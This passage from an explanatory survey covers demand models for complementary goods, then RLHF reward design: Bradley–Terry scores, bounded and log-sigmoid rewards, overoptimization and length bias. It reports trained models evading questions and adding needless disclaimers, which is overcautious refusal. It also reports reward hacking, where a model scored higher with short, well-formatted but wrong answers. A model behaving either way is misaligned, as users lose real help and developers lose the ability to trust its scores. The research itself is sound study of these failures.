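The evidence on particular complements is weaker. Ruiz and colleagues identified them with a model of all 5,590 items. To save computing time, they left shoppers' planning out of this model, although their simulation had shown that planning matters for identifying complements. Many of the pairs are convincing, such as hot dogs with buns and tortillas with taco seasoning. But the second-strongest complement for a bottle of mustard was a pack of forks, perhaps because people buy both for picnics. In SHOPPER, each customer's tastes change only with the season, so the purpose of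 a trip can appear as an interaction between goods. Ruiz and colleagues suggest modelling the separate needs behind a single basket as future work.

#### Why substitutes are harder to find

Substitutes are hard to detect from shared baskets because most pairs of grocery items rarely share one. The average item in these data appears in roughly 1,070 of the 570,878 baskets, so two unrelated items that common would appear together by chance in about two. Finding them together in none is therefore very weak evidence that they are substitutes. A pair of complements that shared 100 baskets would be easy to spot.

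Ruiz and colleagues worked around this by looking at what else people buy. They call two items exchangeable if a basket containing only the first leads to much the same predictions about other purchases as a basket containing only the second. Two brands of taco shells are exchangeable because people buy both with beans and salsa. But people also buy hot dogs and buns with similar items, so they treat a pair as likely substitutes only if the two are exchangeable and not complementary.

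The method mostly found items of the same type, such as different packs of tortillas. It also ranked ketchup as the third most exchangeable item for a bottle of mustard, although many people put both on a hot dog. Exchangeability measures whether two goods play similar roles in a basket, which makes substitution plausible, but it doesn't measure whether having one lowers the value of the other.

### Soda, snacks and tastes that change

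Tastes can also move together from week to week. *Bundle Choice Model with Endogenous Regressors* (Sun, 2024) extends Gentzkow's model to allow for this. It uses 163,434 weekly choices by 4,143 households in two American cities in 2011 to study how a tax on sugary drinks would affect other purchases. The model covers sugary soft drinks, diet soft drinks, carbonated water, milk drinks and salty snacks, which form 32 possible bundles.

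The price a household pays can also depend on demand, since a household that loves a product may search for bargains and shops may change prices when demand changes. Sun therefore used prices in other cities and the number of shops a household visited that week to isolate price differences that were unlikely to reflect the household's own tastes.

Households bought sugary drinks and salty snacks in the same week 1.44 times as often as they would have if the two purchases were unrelated. For sugary drinks and milk drinks the ratio was almost the same, at 1.46. A learner that looked only at joint purchases would treat the two pairs alike, but they responded differently to prices:

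| Good | Change in purchases if sugary drinks cost 10% more |
|---|---|
| Sugary soft drinks | −6.7% |
| Diet soft drinks | −1.2% |
| Salty snacks | −0.3% |
| Milk drinks | −0.05% (indistinguishable from zero) |

Sun concluded that sugary drinks and snacks are weak complements, while sugary drinks and milk drinks are independent. If so, a soda tax would slightly reduce snack purchases without pushing people towards sugary milk drinks.

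The result for diet drinks is more surprising, because we might expect people to switch to them when sugary drinks become more expensive. It may arise because each observation covers a household's purchases over a week. One family member may drink regular cola and another diet, and a shopper who goes to the soft drinks aisle for one may pick up the other. Sun notes that Γ can include the costs of shopping and a liking for variety. So two goods can be complements in a household's shopping even if having one doesn't make anyone enjoy the other more.

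In 50 simulated datasets, Sun's full model estimated responses to prices more accurately than versions with fixed tastes or without the correction for prices. For one pair of complements, the typical error was 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the simpler versions. However, Sun generated the datasets from the full model, which gave it an advantage.

### Doing without an assumed noise curve

Gentzkow, Ruiz and colleagues, and Sun all assume a particular distribution for the noise in people's choices. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* shows that we can sometimes find the sign of Γ without that assumption, by comparing choices in two periods.

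Suppose that only the price of A changes between two periods. When A is cheap, 60% of people buy both goods, and when A is expensive, 50% buy neither. These shares add up to 110%, so if the distribution of tastes is the same in both periods, at least 10% of people must have tastes that lead them to buy both goods when A is cheap and neither when A is expensive.

If we set the utility of buying nothing to zero for one of these people, u(B) must be below zero, because they don't buy B alone when A is expensive. When A is cheap, they add B to A, so u(B) + Γ must be above zero. The price of B hasn't changed, so u(B) is the same in both cases and Γ must be positive. This holds for any correlation between tastes for A and B, and it doesn't require a logistic or normal curve.

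For goods that people seldom buy, the two shares will rarely add up to more than 100%. In Sun's data, fewer than 10% of weekly choices included both sugary drinks and snacks. The paper also gives conditions based on whether demand for one good changes when the other becomes more or less attractive, an approach closer to Gentzkow's use of Internet access. The size of Γ is harder to determine than its sign, and the data may give only a range for it, measured relative to another effect, such as that of price.

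Ouyang and Yang (2024), in *Semiparametric Discrete Choice Models for Bundles*, also avoid assuming a particular distribution for the noise and let tastes for the two goods be correlated in any way. One of their methods compares the purchases of people who face similar conditions for good B but different conditions for good A. To learn what affects the interaction between the goods, it compares people who find A alone about equally attractive, and likewise B alone, but who face different values of something that affects only the pair, such as a discount for buying both.

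These methods put conditions on the data instead of assuming a curve. The matching method requires at least one feature of each good to vary continuously over a very wide range, and the features must be unrelated to people's unobserved tastes. Close matches also become harder to find as the number of features grows.

### Learning from logs

A system trained on logs of what people consumed together has the same problem as Gentzkow's first model. When someone reads two articles, plays two songs or buys two products, the log doesn't separate their taste for each item from any effect one item has on the value of the other. Product graphs built from co-purchases are ambiguous in the same way.

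Testing the system on more of the same logs won't necessarily reveal a mistake. In the newspaper example, the shared-taste and complement explanations predict the same reading habits for a new sample of people on a single day. Their predictions differ only when someone changes what is available, as a recommender does when it promotes one item or hides another. A publisher that believed the editions were complements would have promoted its website to sell more newspapers, and in Washington it would have lost print readers.

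A platform can create the kind of variation that Gentzkow had to search for. It could hide one item from a random group of users and see whether they consume more or less of another item. It could also track the same person over time, though an account shared by a family would still mix several people's tastes, as Sun's households may have.

The log must also include the goods both separately and together. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats each interaction as an extra component of utility whose quantity is the product of the two goods' quantities. A provider therefore can't vary that component independently of the two goods.

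Suppose a platform offers two items only as a package, and their joint utility is α + β + Γ, as in the earlier example of a learner with complements. The log then contains only people with both items or neither, so the platform can estimate the total but not how much of it is Γ. If the total is 5, the items could be worth 1 each with a Γ of 3, or 4 each with a Γ of −3. More users would make the estimate of 5 more precise without helping to distinguish these cases. To do that, the platform would have to offer each item alone, or ask people about bundles they have never had.

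## Do reward models recognise when a response is good enough?

A reward model scores a whole response, so it could in principle learn when an answer needs nothing more. Its usual training data provide little evidence of this, because each comparison records which response a person preferred but not how much the difference mattered.

### What a Bradley–Terry score measures

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose the first over the second. If 90% choose the first response, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is about 2.2. At 99% the gap is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. The step from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, slightly more than the step from 50% to 90%.

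A large gap in reward means that people reliably prefer one response, though it may be only slightly better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of correcting an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would notice either improvement, so both have choice rates near 100% and the Bradley–Terry model treats them as equally important.

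*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proved that fitting the model recovers people's choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can reproduce them. Otherwise, the fit finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that are common in the data. Either way, the fit determines the scores only up to a constant added to all of them, so no particular score can mean "good enough".

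Whitfill and Slocum proved that a training method that uses only which response won each comparison cannot always find the model people would most prefer. Suppose one model fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, even though the first does far more good.

They therefore had five people state how much they would pay for the better response in each of over 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the worse response was only a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was worth 6.34 on their scale. In another, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the more formal and informative one was worth only 0.13 more. A model trained on these stated amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That test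 favours the model trained on stated amounts, and nobody had to pay. Still, the result suggests people can report the size of an improvement fairly consistently.

### How training magnifies a small improvement

The penalty in RLHF for drifting from the original model is usually a constant τ (tau) times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the original ones. If π₀(y) is the original probability of response y and u(y) is the score used in training, the policy with the best average score after the penalty is

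π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(u(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows what this formula does to two very good responses, one with a 99% chance of beating a reference response and the other with a 99.9% chance. If τ = 1 and u is the raw Bradley–Terry score, training multiplies each response's probability in proportion to its odds of beating the reference, which are 99 and 999. The ratio of the better response's probability to the other's therefore grows about tenfold. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't measure that difference reliably.

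A weaker penalty makes this more extreme. At τ = 0.1, the factor of 10 is raised to the tenth power, so it becomes about 11 billion.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues start from a definition of "good" and work out which score training should use.

1. A response is good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the raw scores of the response and the reference, and σ is the logistic curve.
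2. The trained model should produce the responses that the original model would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) · P(good).
3. When τ = 1, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · e^u(y). The two match if u is the logarithm of P(good).

The score for training is therefore

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

For other values of τ, the same score gives probabilities proportional to π₀(y) · P(good)^(1/τ). Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant in the raw scores.

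Training now weights responses by their probability of beating the reference instead of their odds. In the example, the ratio of the weights is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, so training hardly favours the better response. Even at τ = 0.1, the ratio is only about 1.09.

| Raw score minus reference | Chance of beating the reference | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | −4.02 |
| −2 | 11.9% | −2.13 |
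| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 2 | 88.1% | −0.13 |
| 4 | 98.2% | −0.02 |

Raising the raw score by 2 adds 1.89 to the transformed score at the bottom of the table but only 0.11 at the top, so training concentrates on prompts where the responses are still poor. Although the gains shrink, the transformed score always rises with the raw score. If a padded answer wrongly gets a higher raw score than a concise one, it gets a higher transformed score too. Because the ranking stays the same, the transformation also has no effect when a system generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score from a single reward model.

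The reference score determines what counts as good enough. If it is too low, training stops improving responses too early. If it is too high, nearly every response falls in the range where the transformed score is almost a linear function of the original, so the transformation changes little. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before RLHF and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores.

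That percentile depends on the model's abilities, not on what the user needs. An average response to an easy question may fully satisfy the user, while even an 85th-percentile response to a hard one may be wrong. The transformation imposes diminishing returns above a point the developer chooses, without measuring where people's returns diminish. It also treats the spelling correction and the medical one alike if both have the same chance of beating their references.

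### Good on every property

When developers train a separate reward model for each property, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they can add the transformed scores. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the properties are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on every property. This follows because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

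In their example, one response is fairly strong on two properties and another is weak on one but excellent on the other:

| Response | Beats reference on A | Beats reference on B | Product of odds | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 81 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 81 | 0.45 |

Adding raw scores multiplies the odds, so training at τ = 1 favours neither response. Adding transformed scores multiplies the probabilities, and training then favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. The two properties are complements on the probability scale, because a gain on one raises the product more when the other is high. Taking logarithms makes them additive, as it did for the utility function xy.

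The theorem assumes that, for a given prompt and response, people's judgements of whether the response is good on one property are independent of their judgements on another. Developers can't check this from the separate reward models. If half of people find a response helpful and half find it harmless, the share who find it both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, while independence implies 25%. The assumption doesn't affect which response is better in the example above, because the share must be between 80% and 90% for the balanced response and between 44% and 45% for the lopsided one. Developers can also give each reward its own threshold, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues do.

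### Wang and colleagues' experiments

The researchers used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and two data sets from the AI company Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for RLHF. They ran 20,000 training steps at each of several penalty strengths.

A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, checked whether responses after RLHF scored above the 85th percentile of responses before it for helpfulness, and above the 95th for harmlessness. A larger version of PaLM 2 compared the responses directly. Training on transformed scores gave higher win rates than training on raw scores on both tests and at every level of drift.

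For a similar amount of drift, the transformed scores also led to fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. The trained models were less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models overvalued.

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem about several properties by counting how often responses beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the sum of transformed scores with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. The transformed sum did better in RLHF, and also when the system picked the best of up to 191 responses. It was ahead even when the model had drifted little and had few chances to exploit errors in the reward models, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the preference for balance.

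Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid curve changed nothing, and using the curve with the same reference for every prompt made results worse. However, no people judged the final responses, and the larger reward model may share errors with the smaller one because both were trained on the same data.

### Later tests of bounded rewards

Later work supports limiting very high scores, but a different formula did better. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses the probability of beating a reference response instead of its logarithm (the middle column of the table of transformed scores), so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

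They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, then compared Gemma's responses before and after RLHF. The win rates below are corrected for response length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
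| Reward model with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Raw score rescaled by its lowest and highest values | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid did far better than the raw score but still left the model slightly worse than before RLHF. Its treatment of excellent responses is probably not the reason, because the logarithm of a probability near 1 is almost the probability minus 1, so the log-sigmoid and PAR reward those responses in nearly the same way. The two formulas differ more for poor responses, which can score very negatively under the log-sigmoid but never below 0 under PAR. They also used different references, the 85th percentile for the log-sigmoid and ten sampled responses for PAR.

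Fu and colleagues think bounded rewards help mainly because large rewards destabilise the critic, a network PPO uses to predict rewards. PAR helped less with a method that has no critic, and in one such experiment the raw score did slightly better, with a win rate of about 84% against PAR's 81%. They also found that PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training and mostly keeps the model from getting worse after that point. A bounded reward can therefore be useful even if people's valuations have no upper limit.

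In a small human check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses. One preferred the PAR-trained model's responses 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to an AI judge's 68.5%.

Bounding a reward can also stop learning. In *SHIFT* (2026), a study of video generators, a logistic reward was so flat near 0 and 1 that the differences between samples almost vanished and training stalled. *SHIFT* went back to raw scores and limited the size of the training signal instead. The logistic reward was not centred on a reference, and Fu and colleagues likewise found that uncentred rewards worked worse.

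### Satisfied people, failing proxies and flat scores

A levelling-off in any of these measurements could have several causes, and researchers often use similar words for them.

- People may be satisfied, so that further improvements are worth little or nothing to them.
- The proxy may stop tracking quality, so that its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.
- The reward model's scores may flatten, so that responses people still value differently get nearly the same score.

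To measure how proxy reward models fail, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised responses against the proxies. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

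They measured drift as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these formulas for the gain in gold score:

- picking the best of n responses: R = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

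The fall in the gold model's scores is evidence of a failing proxy, because the gold model never changed. If the responses had simply reached a satiation point, the scores would have levelled off, but later responses scored lower than earlier ones. The decline was also smaller with larger proxies, and people's satiation points don't depend on the size of the network that imitates them.

People can reach satiation in one feature of a response, and a proxy that misses this can fail. Gao and colleagues describe a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are always better, so it keeps favouring length after extra length stops helping. Their curves can't show whether this happened, because the horizontal axis measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, not length or any other feature of its responses.

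Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall on their own. If true quality and an independent error are normally distributed with equal variance, quality rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so it would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that this differs from overfitting, because the model does get better at the proxy task, which was never quite the right one.

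#### Evidence about people

A gold model is only a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Newer studies have the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on votes for Reddit stories, and warns that agreement with it would not establish quality as people judge it, or a decline in that quality.

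In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) did ask people which responses were better. They collected two language models' responses to 1,000 prompts, and their best reward model disagreed with people in roughly 40% of cases. It had done well on standard tests, so the problem was judging the language models' own responses. They use "saturation" in yet another sense, for the point at which better reward models and better starting models no longer improve the result of RLHF.

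Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness at high scores. Their reward model predicted the chance that a response would beat a reference. These predictions matched the AI judge's verdicts up to about 80%, but matched them less closely above that.

#### Slower gains without satisfaction

Returns to optimisation can diminish even if every unit of quality is worth the same. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the quality of each response as a random draw from a bell curve. Finding an even better response gets harder as the search goes on, and the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

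√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Doubling the gain takes four times as much drift and about the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for instance a trillion instead of 1,000. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Anyone who saw only the flattening curve might conclude that people no longer cared about improvements, but in this model they value each one as much as the last.

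#### Telling excellent responses apart

Flattening the scores of excellent responses makes sense if the reward model can't tell them apart, but it has a drawback if the differences matter. Calculations in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) show that errors in scoring the best responses do the most damage, because the exponential in the formula for the best policy gives those responses the most weight. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly came close to the best achievable win rate at moderate drift.

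Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write grading criteria for each prompt and refine them by comparing pairs of strong responses. Training on the refined criteria raised a model's win rate against a stronger model from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical ones. The original criteria had therefore missed differences that affected the verdicts of the judge, also GPT-4.1. But a win rate measures how often a response is better, not by how much, so these differences might matter little to a user.

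### When is a response long enough?

Length is a natural place to look for satiation, because adding detail can improve an answer up to a point and then make it harder to use. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, training on the raw score more than doubled the average length of responses and cut the win rate to almost zero, while PAR made responses about a third longer and improved them. But length may not have caused the drop in win rate, because some of the responses from raw-score training were incoherent, and one described Caribbean holidays at length without giving the price comparison the user had asked for.

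Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, plotted a reward model's scores against response length. The scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this as consistent with each extra token adding less information as responses grow. The curve doesn't show that people stop wanting more at 75 words, because the scores come from a reward model and the responses answer different questions.

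Zhao and colleagues then trained a reward model to ignore the part of the score that length could predict. Its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people had preferred the longer response, but rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had preferred the shorter one. When the system picked the best of eight responses, the average length fell from 148 to 125 tokens and the length-corrected win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, so some of the original preference for length was unhelpful. The researchers leave open whether human preferences should be independent of length, since thorough answers tend to be longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) has a narrower goal of ensuring that extra words alone never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer.

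Judges of medical answers still tend to favour longer ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher for single questions and 3 places higher in six-turn conversations. If the gain per doubling were constant, each extra word would still add less, because going from 200 to 400 words would add only as much as going from 100 to 200. The preference for length may not serve patients. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer, and that answers that did well in comparisons tended to do worse on safety criteria.

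It is hard to tell whether human judges prefer a response for its length or its content. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed which output was longer, but concluded that this couldn't isolate a bias towards length, because rewriting a response to a new word count may also change its quality.

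People also want responses of different lengths. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who more often asked for shorter responses gave length less weight when choosing between responses.

Averaging over people with different satiation points can hide satiation completely. Suppose one user values answers of 100, 200 and 300 words at 3, 2 and 1, and another values them at 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2 at every length, so a reward model trained on both users would score all three lengths equally, although the first user has had enough at 100 words and the second still wants more at 200. To find each person's satiation point, a developer would need to show that person the same answer at several lengths and ask how much better or worse each version is.

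## What happens when several reward scores are added together?

Adding a response's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness sets a fixed exchange rate between the two. If the total is

R = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × harmlessness,

a response that loses one point of harmlessness keeps its total if it gains w₂/w₁ points of helpfulness. The rate is the same for a dangerous response as for a harmless one. Economists call goods perfect substitutes when a person will always swap them at the same rate. The term doesn't mean that Γ is negative. As in any additive model, it is zero.

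Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a user in a county jail who asks about common ways to escape. One response recommends destroying the building, while the other mentions broken windows and warns of possible harm. If the first scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and the second scores 1 for each, adding the scores with equal weights gives both a total of 2, so training favours neither.

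If helpfulness and harmlessness were complements, extra helpfulness would be worth more in a harmless response than in a harmful one. That seems closer to how most people would judge the prisoner's question, since better instructions for destroying a building make the response worse. A weighted sum can't express this, whatever the weights.

Changing the weights would separate these two responses, but it can't always make a good compromise score highest. Suppose three responses have scores of (9, 0), (0, 9) and (4, 4). For any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided responses gets at least 4.5, while the balanced one gets 4. Multiplying the two scores would favour the balanced response by 16 to 0. Taking the lower score, the rule that fits pairs of shoes, would also favour it, by 4 to 0.

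### Penalising low scores

Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who first released their study in 2025 and presented it in 2026, reshape a score before adding it to the others. They start from the Inada conditions, the economists' assumptions about bread described earlier. Their transformation of a score r is

- U(r − τ + 1) if r is above a threshold τ
- β·(r − τ) if r is at or below it,

where U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln C if γ = 1. The threshold marks a satisfactory score, β sets the penalty for falling short of it, and γ sets how fast returns diminish above it. (These symbols have nothing to do with their earlier uses.)

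The researchers transformed only the harmlessness score, with β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. Scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 then become 1.39, 0.69, −2 and −6. The response about destroying the building now totals 4 − 4 = 0, and the milder one totals 1 + 0.69 = 1.69.

The transformation doesn't fully satisfy the Inada conditions, one of which is that the first crumb of bread is almost infinitely valuable. It is linear below the threshold, so two extra points of helpfulness still make up for one lost point of harmlessness, however harmful the response is. The response about destroying the building, for example, would win again if it scored 10 for helpfulness.

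To test the method, the researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger Gemma model judged the trained model's responses against those of a baseline trained on the plain sum of the reward scores. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the 75% to 61%.

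The baseline was also weak. Asked about hot dog toppings, it offered pleasantries and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor.

The researchers then removed each half of the transformation in turn:

| Transformation | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| No extra penalty on low scores (β = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| No diminishing returns on high scores (γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% |

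Without the extra penalty, the model mostly dodged questions. Removing diminishing returns instead made it somewhat less harmless and somewhat more helpful, which suggests that the penalty matters more. The evasiveness is still odd, because diminishing returns on harmlessness should have made evasion less rewarding.

The study's other runs are a reason to be cautious about the main result. When γ = 0 and β = 1, the formula reduces to r − τ, so the transformation only adds a constant to the reward, which shouldn't change which model is best. Yet five such runs won 47% to 75% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 51% to 67% on helpfulness. One of them, which added 3 to every helpfulness score, won 75% and 52%, the same as the main result. The main result may therefore reflect variation between training runs, or a side effect of the constant, rather than the shape of the curve. The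 drop to 7% is too large to dismiss in the same way.

### A higher total with fewer correct answers

Simple rules can also supply the scores. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 mathematics problems with three rewards between 0 and 1:

- accuracy, for a correct final answer
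- format, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required blocks
- length, with full marks up to 2,800 tokens and none from 3,000.

With equal weights, the model learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 even though the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the combined score for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

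Yuan and colleagues call this failure aggregation-induced reward hacking because it comes from adding rewards that each measure something the developer wants. A correct answer in the wrong format gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format.

The mistake is also hard to undo. The training method, GRPO, generates eight attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt is wrong, the accuracy reward doesn't distinguish between them. If the attempts are independent, all eight are wrong in about 9% of groups when accuracy is 0.258 and in about 47% when it is 0.090.

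The learning process is not the only cause, because hard problems involve a real trade-off. A correct, tidy, short answer still gets the highest possible total, but long reasoning can hit the length limit and lose the rewards for tidiness and brevity. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model trained with fixed weights averaged a higher total than one trained with the researchers' method (1.94 points against 1.16), even though it got only 7% of answers right, against 32%.

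#### Weights that follow the weakest score

Their method recalculates the weights during training. For each reward it tracks a running mean μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the mean Δ, and multiplies three terms:

- shortfall: softplus(k₁·(average of all the means − μ))
- volatility: 1 + λ·σ/μ
- lack of progress: softplus(−k₂·Δ).

Softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. The method then rescales the three products so that the weights average 1.

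Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length each average 0.95, and all three averages are steady. With the researchers' settings (k₁ = 5, λ = 1) and all-or-nothing rewards, the weight is about 2.8 on accuracy and about 0.1 each on format and length. A wrong answer with the right format and length then earns 0.2 points instead of 2.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of test problems:

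| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics, while training with adaptive weights made it better. But the last column, which Yuan and colleagues label "Overall", ranks the fixed-weight model first, even though it got far fewer answers right. That column is an unweighted average of the three criteria, so, like the reward, it lets tidiness make up for wrong answers.

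Fixed weights didn't always do this badly. On another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, they raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, while adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%. On Qwen3-4B, switching from GRPO to PPO raised accuracy with fixed weights to 54.3%, close to the 57.8% for adaptive weights with PPO. With GRPO, doubling the fixed weight on accuracy gave 45.9%. The researchers report no results for a larger fixed weight, although their own method can raise the ratio well above two to one. Most of the results come from single training runs.

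Adaptive weights helped less when the rewards moved together. In a test with helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the average score rose only from 78.9 to 79.5.

### Where each reward stops helping

Researchers had seen problems with combined rewards a few years earlier. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

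When a model was trained on each of two rewards alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell as that reward increased. The turning point was called the proxy point. A surface was then fitted to show the evaluation score for each combination of the two rewards. Its highest point was at a different combination from the one given by the two separate proxy points.

An additive score can produce the same shift without any interaction between the rewards. Suppose true quality is −(x − 5)² − (y − 5)², so the best value of x is 5 whatever y is. If x and y start at zero and training on x alone also raises y by half as much, quality peaks at x = 6, because the improvement in y makes up for overshooting on x. By symmetry, the proxy point for training on y alone would also be 6. Correlation between the rewards is therefore enough to make separately measured thresholds wrong.

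Moskovitz and colleagues used the joint proxy points as targets. Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to reach its target and go no further. The weight on a reward rises while the reward is below its target, falls while the reward is above it, and can become negative. This method scored better than a fixed weighted sum and still performed well when training ran three times as long. Results were worse when the targets were 10% higher or lower, or when the separately measured proxy points were used as targets instead.

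The study's evaluation score averaged other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity, so the study doesn't show where people would stop finding a reward useful. Finding the targets also took ten training runs, although the researchers allowed the same number for tuning the fixed weights.

A later test on larger models was less encouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the constraint method to a 7-billion-parameter model, using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. The method kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the stronger model's score continued to change. Many different responses can get the same proxy score, so quality can change even when that score doesn't. Dai and colleagues were promoting their own method. They also used one proxy at a time, so they didn't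 test how thresholds for several rewards work together.

### Criteria that have to hold together

For tasks without a checkable answer, many developers now use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model judge checks a response against. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives the response one score.

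*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares several ways of combining the same medical criteria when training Qwen3-4B. It evaluates responses on coverage, which is how well they meet detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, which is how well they meet criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
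|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold jointly | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
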